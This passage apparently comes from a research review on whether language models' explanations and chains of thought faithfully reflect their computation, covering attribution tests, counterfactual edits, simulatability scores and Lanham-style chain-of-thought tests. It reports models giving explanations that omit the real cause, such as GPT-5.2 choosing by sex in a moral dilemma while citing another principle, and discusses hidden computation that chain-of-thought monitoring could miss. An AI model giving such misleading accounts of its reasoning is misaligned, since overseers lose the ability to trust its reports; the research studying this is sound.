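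Barez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence about these mechanisms comes from smaller models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because the basic design is the same. That is a good reason to expect some omissions, but we can't infer from it how serious they are. They also accept that on hard problems a model may need the written steps to reach its answer, in which case the CoT is part of the computation.

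Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought (CoT) that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text must leave out much of a parallel computation. In some models, more than half of the CoTs that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which Barez and colleagues cite as evidence, calls misleading cases "real, though rare" and describes most reasoning chains as faithful.

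Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to disclose every critical cause. They accept that hint tests may overstate the problem, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous when people rely on the text. This argument is persuasive in cases like a doctor checking a diagnosis, who needs to know about a decisive factor even if the model usually mentions such factors. It is less persuasive as an argument that large models' reasoning is generally unfaithful.

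Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on CoT. In 21.7 percent of them, the method or safety argument depended on the CoT reflecting the model's computation. Among medical papers, the share was 40 percent (14 of 35). The first version of the paper, from July 2025, put the overall figure at about 25 percent. The survey shows that researchers often treat plausible text as faithful, so the old warning is still needed. The survey doesn't measure how faithful the text is.

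Barez and colleagues respond to the suggestion that bigger models will close the gap by saying there is no clear evidence that larger models' explanations are becoming more faithful and not just more plausible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* offers some evidence that the explanations contain real information. When other models tried to predict how the best models would behave, the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

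### Repeating the old tests on larger models

*Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) compared RoBERTa-large with Vicuna, a chatbot based on the LLaMA language model, on judging the sentiment of tweets and classifying e-SNLI sentence pairs. Each model had eight labelled examples, which Vicuna received in its prompt and RoBERTa used for light training. Attribution takes a lot of computation on large models, so the comparison covered only 100 test items per dataset.

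The researchers scored words by attention, integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling, which estimates a word's average contribution across different combinations of words. They measured plausibility by agreement with human annotators and faithfulness by how quickly performance fell as they masked the top-scoring words. In the table, higher plausibility scores and lower faithfulness scores are better.

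| Task and model | Measure | Attention | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, RoBERTa | Plausibility | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Tweets, Vicuna | Plausibility | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Tweets, RoBERTa | Faithfulness | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tweets, Vicuna | Faithfulness | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| e-SNLI, RoBERTa | Plausibility | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| e-SNLI, Vicuna | Plausibility | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
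| e-SNLI, RoBERTa | Faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| e-SNLI, Vicuna | Faithfulness | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their findings seem to transfer to large generative models, with Shapley sampling again the best method. Shapley sampling was best in every comparison on Vicuna, but on RoBERTa in this setting, integrated gradients was slightly more faithful on both tasks. The gaps between methods were wider on Vicuna in three of the four comparisons, but for faithfulness on e-SNLI they were wider on RoBERTa. Attention also went from the least faithful method to the second most faithful on that task. With only 100 items, the small differences mean little. The results support the older warning that the best method depends on the model more than they support a general recommendation of Shapley sampling.

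Some rankings of attribution methods hold across model sizes. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) introduces a method that outperformed those it was compared with on BERT, three other fairly small models and Llama-2. However, the tests used only text classification tasks, and the researchers were evaluating their own method.

Heyen and colleagues computed LIME explanations for four sizes of the classifier DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 22 to 304 million parameters. They used 100 texts per dataset. On CoS-e, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers, comprehensiveness rose steadily from 0.304 in the smallest model to 0.391 in the largest. On e-SNLI it rose from 0.726 to 0.778. On MNLI it rose, fell and rose again, with the largest model only slightly ahead.

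Overlap with the words people had marked barely changed, going from 0.233 to 0.230 on CoS-e and from 0.282 to 0.256 on e-SNLI. Heyen and colleagues suspect this means LIME is misaligned with the models' internal processes, but they note that the rise in comprehensiveness suggests otherwise. A simpler interpretation, based on the older findings, is that plausibility and faithfulness are different properties, so one can rise while the other stays flat.

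However, the experiment is weak evidence about scale. The models answered only 33 to 38 percent of the CoS-e questions correctly, and even the largest DeBERTa is a small classifier. Crothers and colleagues' warning about comparing deletion scores between models also applies.

### Asking a model which words mattered

Unlike BERT, a generative model can be prompted to name the important words itself. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared these prompted rationales with attributions on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were natural language inference (e-SNLI), checking claims against evidence, and identifying medical occupations from short biographies. They masked the words each method chose and measured how often the model's answer changed, which they called the flip rate. A higher flip rate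 suggests a more faithful explanation.

At first, the test hardly worked on e-SNLI. Mistral 7B was right on only 31 percent of items, about chance for three labels, and masking every word never changed its answer. Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" on more than 80 percent of items. If a model gives nearly the same answer whatever the text, low flip rates reveal little about its explanations. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that such low accuracy explains earlier findings that faithfulness varies unpredictably by model and task.

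They then fine-tuned the models on the classification tasks, using 5,000 examples for e-SNLI. The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI answers that changed afterwards.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Highest gradients | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |

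Gradients identified words that mattered to the prediction much more often than the models did when asked to name them. For Mistral and Llama-3, masking random words had more effect than masking the words the model named. After fine-tuning, the best attribution method beat prompting for every model and task, though sometimes narrowly. Before fine-tuning, the medical biographies were an exception. Llama-3 already had 83 percent accuracy on them, and its own rationales had a flip rate of 36.9 percent, compared with 28.8 percent for the best attribution method.

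Two features of the experiment may make prompted rationales look worse than they are. Models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which could leave the researchers with less text to mask. Fine-tuning also taught the models to classify but not to explain. After fine-tuning, the agreement of Llama-3's e-SNLI rationales with human annotators fell from an F1 score of 43.1 to 30.0. Some of the gap may therefore come from worse instruction-following rather than a general inability to report which words mattered.

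Low accuracy remains a problem in later work. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares self-explanations with SHAP for four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on financial predictions. The models' average ROC-AUC was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. When a model predicts bankruptcy barely better than chance, its explanations of those predictions are a poor guide to how it explains its answers on tasks it can do.

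Training can also improve self-explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models to give one-word explanations that match attributions, which substitute for the unknown true explanations. Faithfulness generally improved, and there was evidence of improvement on classification tasks outside the training set. Large models' prompted rationales can be unfaithful, but the failure rate of models without this training may not apply after it.

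### Using a cheap model to explain an expensive one

If large and small models respond similarly to changes in a text, researchers could explain the large model by studying the small one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, tried this to save money. One LIME explanation takes about 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 examples takes about 50,000, which they estimate would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o.

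For each task, they first sample inputs on which both models give the same answer and compare the cheap model's explanations with the expensive model's. The cheap model passes if a statistical test shows, with 99 percent confidence, that its explanations are on average at least 90 percent as accurate. Then, for each new input, they use the cheap model's explanation only if the two models agree on the answer. Otherwise they pay for an explanation from the expensive model.

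Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by fitting LIME's simple model to the cheap model's responses, then counting how often it predicts what the expensive model does with altered versions of the same text. Across twelve models, explanations from cheap models were over 90 percent as accurate as those from expensive ones and cost 88.2 percent less. The savings depended on the task. With LIME and GPT-4o, cheap models available through a paid service cut costs by an average factor of 8.7 on film-review sentences but only 3.4 on multiple-choice exam questions.

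Liu and colleagues also used the explanations to find and remove harmful examples they had planted in GPT-4o's prompts. On the sentiment task, the planted examples had lowered accuracy to below 80 percent. Removing the ones that the cheap model's explanations identified raised it to 94.0 percent, compared with 94.2 percent using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1 percent with random removal.

This is the most direct support for carrying attributions across model sizes, but the checks favour a positive result because they exclude inputs on which the models disagree. The accuracy measure can also overstate success. If GPT-4o kept the same label for 90 percent of the altered texts, a simple model that always predicted that label would score 90 percent without identifying any important words. Predicting GPT-4o's behaviour well also doesn't prove that a smaller model works the same way, since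 two models can respond alike for different reasons. The smaller models were generative and had at least half a billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that BERT could be used in their place.

### Evidence beyond short classification tasks

In most of these comparisons, a model chooses one label for a short text, much as in the research on BERT. Fayyaz and colleagues included GPT-4 Turbo, but only to compare its rationales with human ones. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the dispute over attention weights to models that generate text, the largest of which has 3.2 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues included short written answers, but gave each one a single score for its similarity in meaning to the original answer.

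Walker and Ewetz tested attribution on longer answers, using models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their method traces influence through the text the model itself has written. On two question-answering datasets, it was more faithful than ordinary attribution in all 40 comparisons that used the two 8-billion-parameter models, by an average of 11 percent. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16 percent. Studies of classifiers could not have found this weakness in ordinary attribution, because a classifier writes no text before its label. The view that the old findings carry over to the much longer reasoning of frontier models depends more on Barez and colleagues' argument about how transformers work than on repeated attribution experiments.

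## The view that larger models explain themselves more faithfully

People who hold this view accept that well-written text is no proof of faithfulness. They object to using the failures of small models, such as T5-base with its template-like explanations, as evidence about large ones. To explain a decision, a model has to work out which parts of the input mattered and then describe them. If larger models are better at this, the failure rates measured on small models don't apply to them.

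Since 2025, researchers have tested this idea with inserted words, edits that should change the model's answer, and predictions of the model's behavior. All three tests concern explanatory faithfulness, not causal faithfulness.

### Which inserted words an explanation mentions

In Atanasova and colleagues' test, an explanation is unfaithful if an inserted word changes the label and the explanation doesn't mention it. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues pointed out two faults in this test. A model that repeats its whole input as its explanation can never fail, because the inserted word always appears, even though the repetition doesn't show which words mattered. The test also only registers changes of label, so an insertion that moves a label's probability from 49 to 51 percent counts as important, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 percent does not.

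Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), measures how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the labels before and after the insertion, the shift is the total variation distance

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The CCT score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. To score well, a model must mention influential words more often than words that made no difference.

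*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters. The text describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the model must decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model assigned a probability of 99.8 percent to "neutral" and 0.2 percent to "entailment". Adding "greyish" before "building" lowered "neutral" to 6.1 percent and raised "entailment" to 93.8 percent. The model's new explanation, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, sounds reasonable but doesn't mention "greyish", the word that reversed the answer.

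The 2024 experiments showed that the original test could be badly misleading. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers, Llama 2 models omitted an influential word only 24 to 32 percent of the time, the lowest rate on any of the three datasets. But the CCT correlation never exceeded 0.083, because the explanations repeated large parts of the question and so mentioned influential and irrelevant words almost equally often. On e-SNLI, where the explanations were more selective, the 70-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.411 when it answered before explaining. The 7-billion and 13-billion models had correlations of 0.245 and 0.227, so only the largest model showed an improvement.

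### Separating faithfulness from length

Three models from one family can't establish a trend. Siegel and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families. The open models had 500 million to 72 billion parameters, and a few were proprietary models of undisclosed size, such as GPT-4o mini. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into texts from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE (in which the model must pick out the sentence that violates common sense). They kept the 5 percent of altered texts that read most naturally and ran 20,000 insertions per dataset.

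They also made the complaint about repeating the input precise. If a model's mentions of words had no statistical relationship to the words' influence, it could still get a perfect score on the original test, but it would score zero on the CCT.

The CCT requires the probability of every label, which companies don't always provide for proprietary models. The phi-CCT replaces the size of the shift in those probabilities with a yes or no for whether the label changed, so it needs only the model's text output. It accounted for 92 percent of the variance in CCT scores, compared with 9 percent for the original counterfactual test.

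However, any correlation of this kind depends on how often insertions change the model's answer, and they rarely do. On ComVE, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed the answer of the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inserted words change a model's label. When asked to be brief, the model mentions 50 of these influential words and 45 of the other 900. When asked to be thorough, it mentions 90 of the influential words and 405 of the others. The phi-CCT is 0.46 for the brief explanations and 0.27 for the thorough ones. If half of the insertions had changed the label and the model had mentioned each kind of word at the same rate as before, the scores would have been 0.50 and 0.48. The brief explanations look much more faithful in the first case mainly because influential words are rare.

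F-AUROC removes this dependence by treating the explanation as a detector of influential words. The researchers ask for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of irrelevant words mentioned. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points, together with (0, 0) and (1, 1). It ranges from 0.5, when explanations mention influential words no more often than irrelevant ones, to 1. In the example above, the two points are (0.05, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.9), which give an area of 0.815. Repeating the whole input doesn't raise the score, because it only produces the point (1, 1), which is already included.

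Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones. Every measure also rose with accuracy on the underlying tasks, and F-AUROC correlated with it most closely. Larger Qwen 2.5 models could mention more of the influential words without mentioning more of the irrelevant ones, so they were not just writing longer explanations. Training models to follow instructions gave them control over the length of their explanations but did not clearly improve the trade-off between including influential words and leaving out irrelevant ones.

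This is good evidence of a trend among open models, though the test has limitations. It counts a word as mentioned even if the explanation calls it irrelevant, but not if the explanation uses a synonym. It also can't detect redundant reasons. If a sentence already contains enough evidence for a label, adding a second sufficient reason barely changes the probabilities, even if the model uses both.

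### Whether a model can change its own answer

An explanation can also be an edit. Researchers might ask a model that rated a film review negative to change as little of the review as possible to make its own rating positive. The edit is a counterfactual self-explanation because it implies that the changed words were responsible for the original answer. Researchers can check it by giving the edited text back to the model in a fresh conversation.

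Kalyvas and colleagues used this check on ERASER's film reviews and e-SNLI pairs. In one example, the model changes "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The table gives the flip rate, the percentage of edits that change the model's answer, for their basic prompt.

| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, 1B | 3.0 | 22.4 |
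| LLaMA 3, 3B | 43.7 | 20.7 |
| LLaMA 3, 8B | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| LLaMA 3, 70B | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 16.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 21.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 80.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 92.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 94.0 | 93.7 |

Across the datasets, model families and prompts, the flip rate rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size (95 percent confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). The gains were uneven. On film reviews, LLaMA's flip rate rose 77 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but less than 3 between 8 and 70 billion. The largest Qwen models were already close to 95 percent, so they could not gain another 12 points. The average reflects small models catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend it to frontier models.

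The larger models' edits also fell more often within the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. For Qwen on film reviews, the share rose from 30 percent in the smallest model to 59 percent in the largest, averaged over the prompts. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. However, asking the model to list the important words before editing gave the closest match to the human marks in 15 of 20 comparisons, but did not consistently raise the flip rate. The older warning about human agreement therefore still applies, because a prompt can bring a model's edits closer to human annotations without making its explanations more faithful.

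An earlier study by Madsen and colleagues found a much less orderly pattern. They tested two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon, plus one Mistral model, on film reviews, two sets of reading questions and a task like e-SNLI. They asked the models for edits, lists of important words, and copies of the text with those words redacted. A list or redaction counted as faithful if the model could no longer give its answer without those words. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, edits were faithful only on film reviews, while word lists were faithful only on the e-SNLI-like task and the simpler reading questions. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, was far better than any other model at naming the important words in film reviews.

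Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general, but their results generally improved with model size. The main exception was Falcon, whose larger version was also slightly less accurate at the tasks. This fits the idea that explanations improve with ability, and that size matters mostly because larger models are usually more capable. The differences between tasks are harder to explain this way. A good flip rate on film reviews is little evidence of how the same model will explain a different kind of decision.

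### Whether an explanation helps predict behavior

Some tests become less useful as models improve. Hint tests, for example, plant a cue to an answer and check whether a model that follows it admits doing so. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably, and Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers call this the vanishing signal problem and extend it to tests that look for errors in a model's reasoning. If a model rarely follows the cue or makes an error, the test has few chances to detect an unfaithful explanation. A low failure count then reflects the model's accuracy more than its honesty. Tests that insert words have a similar problem, because the insertions seldom changed Qwen's answers on ComVE.

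*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input, as a faithful explanation should. This doesn't require fooling the model. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has no heart disease and cites the patient's youth. An observer would expect a different answer for an otherwise identical patient who is much older. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was misleading.

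Other language models act as the observers. Each one sees the original case, the model's answer and a second case, and predicts the answer to the second case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the observers' accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ is their accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanations produce. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. The same rise from 0.50 gives a gain of only 0.12, because there was more room to improve. A negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

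The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered medical diagnosis, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They made each pair from real records that differed in at most two features, rather than by inserting words, so both cases were realistic. They averaged the results over five observer models. The table shows observers' accuracy and the gain for ten of the models. The last column gives the share of highly misleading explanations, those after which all five observers were wrong. All figures are percentages.

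| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
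| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11 to 37 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-explanations are merely plausible. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose at every step from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the highest gain overall, 36.5 percent, came from Gemma 3 with only 4 billion. The case for size weakens near the top of the range, with no clear trend among the proprietary models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8 percent, above the larger Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash scored above Gemini 3 Pro. More reasoning effort produced a small improvement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5.2.

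The researchers suggest that weak models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of ability. They report that *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) also found that large models were not necessarily better than medium-sized ones. Kalyvas and colleagues' flip rates levelled off too, but they did so as they approached 100 percent, while the scores in this study stalled at about a third of the possible gain. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8 percent, more than twice the actual figure.

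The gain also varied widely by subject, which the averages do not show. It was 42.8 percent on a diabetes dataset and 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where it was negative for some models, including Gemma 3 12B at −30.4 percent. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Both choices killed the men, which suggests that the model chose based on sex, but its explanations never mentioned sex. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

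That case was not typical of the misleading explanations. In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing education or occupation did. The models seem to have had more trouble describing complicated factors than disclosing sensitive ones. The rate of misleading explanations is also somewhat ambiguous, because it counts every explanation after which all five observers were wrong, and some of them might have been wrong without reading it.

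### Whether models know where their answers change

A model may know roughly what matters to its decision without knowing how much of a change would alter it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models know the size of that change. In a blog summary of the paper, Mayne gives the example of a model that rates a man with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease and would switch to low risk at 110. If the model gives 80 as a reading that would have led it to answer "low risk", the explanation is valid but far from minimal. If it gives 125, the change is too small to alter the rating, so the explanation is false, and a doctor who relied on it might prescribe a treatment that leaves the model's assessment unchanged.

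Finding the smallest edit that changes a model's answer is almost impossible in ordinary text, because there are too many edits to try. The researchers therefore built three small datasets on income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. They included every combination of values, which gave between 1,600 and 1,936 cases per dataset, and asked seven models to classify all of them. This showed exactly where each model's answer changed. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

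When asked only for a case that would change their answer, the models usually succeeded, with an average success rate of 97 percent on the income data. But they often made changes so large that success was trivial. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the average success rate on the income data fell to 36 percent. Across all the models and datasets, only 15 percent of these answers were the smallest possible change.

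Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple causes of the failed edits. Unstable answers did not explain them, since 91 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic did not explain them either, at least for the reasoning models, which identified the nearest of four cases at least 98 percent of the time. In the 30 DeepSeek-R1 70B reasoning texts that the researchers read, the model never tried to predict its own answer and wrote as though it were explaining another classifier that it could not consult. Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. A model's general ability had no clear relationship to its performance.

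These results seem to contradict those of Kalyvas and colleagues, in which larger models' edits changed the models' own answers more than 90 percent of the time, even though the prompt asked for minimal edits. The difference is probably due to the material being edited. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word but moves a review far from negative, much as the largest house is far from a cheap one. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text survived the edit, not how close the edited text was to the point where the answer changed. A high flip rate therefore shows that a model can identify which words carry sentiment, but not that it can judge how much sentiment it would take to change its answer.

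### Self-knowledge or task skill

A model could use what it knows about reviews to explain anyone's judgment that a review is positive, including its own. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. If a task has one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, and a model trained to sound plausible will describe it. The explanation will then be accurate even if the model has no access to how it decided. Consistent with this, models that imitated human explanations scored about as well as models that wrote their own. Madsen and colleagues had made a similar point about edits, which can pass the test if a model reproduces human behavior well in both classifying and editing.

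*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* distinguishes between the two possibilities by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If explanations only convey general knowledge of the task, their source should not matter. The table gives the normalized gain in percent, averaged over three models per family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
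|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped observers more than another model's did, and the researchers present this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the other model's explanation produced 88 to 95 percent as much gain, so most of what helped the observers was available to any capable model given the case and the answer.

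The remaining advantage also has several possible causes. Most of these models reason before answering, so they could have drawn on their own reasoning text. That can't explain the advantage for Gemma 3, which doesn't reason this way, though its advantage was the smallest. In their 2026 summary, Mayne and colleagues add that models may have learned facts about their own behavior during training, without observing anything about the decision at hand.

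Research on introspection in language models faces the same difficulty. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model predicts itself better than other models can predict it, but attributes this to the concepts the model has learned rather than to any demonstrated awareness of its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard proposed by Song and colleagues, under which a model must be more reliable about itself than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Beating explanations from a few other models does not meet that standard. Two broad reviews, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), treat the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

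For many purposes, the source of an explanation doesn't matter. One that helps a doctor predict what a model will do with the next patient is useful whether it came from introspection or from knowledge of medicine. The source matters when the model's real reason is one that people would not expect or approve of, as in GPT-5.2's moral dilemma, because general knowledge of the task then produces a respectable reason instead of the real one. Siegel and colleagues propose testing models on ambiguous problems with several reasonable solutions, to see whether the models report the solution they used. Until someone does this at scale, the rising scores are better evidence that models are becoming more skilled than that they are becoming better at introspection.

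Although the models are new, and some were at the frontier in early 2026, every task in these experiments also asks for a single choice about a short input, much as the studies of BERT did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the gain fell to 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B when the inputs changed from tables to written questions about social stereotypes. The sensitive subject may explain the drop, since the moral dilemmas also produced low gains. The paper describes extending its measure from classification to free text as an open problem.

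## The view that larger models depend less on the reasoning they write

The rising scores for self-explanations measure what an explanation mentions, not whether the answer depended on it. Lanham and colleagues tested for dependence by altering the reasoning a model writes before its answer and checking whether the answer changed. They found that larger models usually depended less on that reasoning.

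### Four ways to interfere with a chain of thought

Most of the experiments tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained as a chat assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, and after each one it received a fixed prompt to give the single most likely answer. Of these chains, 89 percent were three to six sentences long.

In the first test, early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked for its answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four did not change the answer. The researchers call such reasoning post-hoc because the model wrote it after the answer was already settled.

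In the second test, another model adds an error to one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continues from there. In one algebra question, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those people own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 percent. After the researchers changed 24 to 20, it calculated 6 percent, so it had clearly used the altered sentence. That answer was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67 percent.

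Even if cutting the chain changes the answer, the words may not be what helped. A longer text gives the model more computation before it must answer, which it might use for steps it never writes down. The third test therefore replaces the chain with filler, a row of dots of varying length. Accuracy did not rise on these tasks, and on two of them it fell slightly, perhaps because a long row of dots is unlike the model's training data. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes the same lack of benefit in Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 but warns against extrapolating it to larger models. Some later frontier models solve slightly more mathematics problems after reading filler, so the 2023 result no longer rules out such hidden computation.

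The fourth test checks whether the model encodes information in its choice of words. Another model, which is not given the question, paraphrases the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model finishes it. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit of the reasoning did not depend on its exact phrasing.

### The area over the curve

To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues turned the early-answering results into one number. They plotted how often the model gave its original answer against the share of the chain it had seen. The score is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at 100 percent, which they call the area over the curve (AOC). They computed it separately for chains of each length and averaged the results, weighting each length by how common it was:

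$$\text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \left(1 - \int_0^1 s_n(u)\,du\right)$$

Here $w_n$ is the share of chains with $n$ sentences, and $s_n(u)$ is the share of answers that match the original when the model receives a fraction $u$ of the chain.

Suppose that, for chains of four sentences, the model gives its original answer 40 percent of the time with no reasoning, then 45, 55 and 80 percent after one, two and three sentences, and 100 percent with the full chain. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.625 under the curve and 0.375 over it, so the AOC is 0.375. If the model always gave its original answer, however much of the chain it saw, the AOC would be 0. A higher AOC therefore means the answer depends more on the written reasoning. The researchers computed the score the same way for the mistakes test, with the position of the mistake on the horizontal axis.

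| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without CoT (%) | Accuracy with CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
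| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

For a single model, reasoning changed more than 60 percent of answers on AQuA but less than 10 percent on each of the three science sets. The accuracy gained from reasoning doesn't explain the order of the tasks well, since an answer can depend on the written reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't improve it. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by almost five points.

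### Larger models and easier questions

Lanham and colleagues then compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Running every test on every model would have taken too much computation, so they measured only how often a model's answer with no reasoning differed from its answer with full reasoning. That rate is the left-hand end of the early-answering curve, and it predicted the results of the longer tests well.

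On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, and on most tasks this rate fell steadily between those sizes. The pattern did not hold for models below 13 billion parameters, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning. On six tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model depended on its written reasoning more than any other model did.

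The proposed explanation is that models don't need written reasoning for questions they can already answer, while very weak models can't use it. Dependence on the reasoning should therefore peak at an intermediate size that varies with the task. To test this, the researchers gave the models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. Dependence fell as models grew, and at any given size it was lower for easier sums. They concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks.

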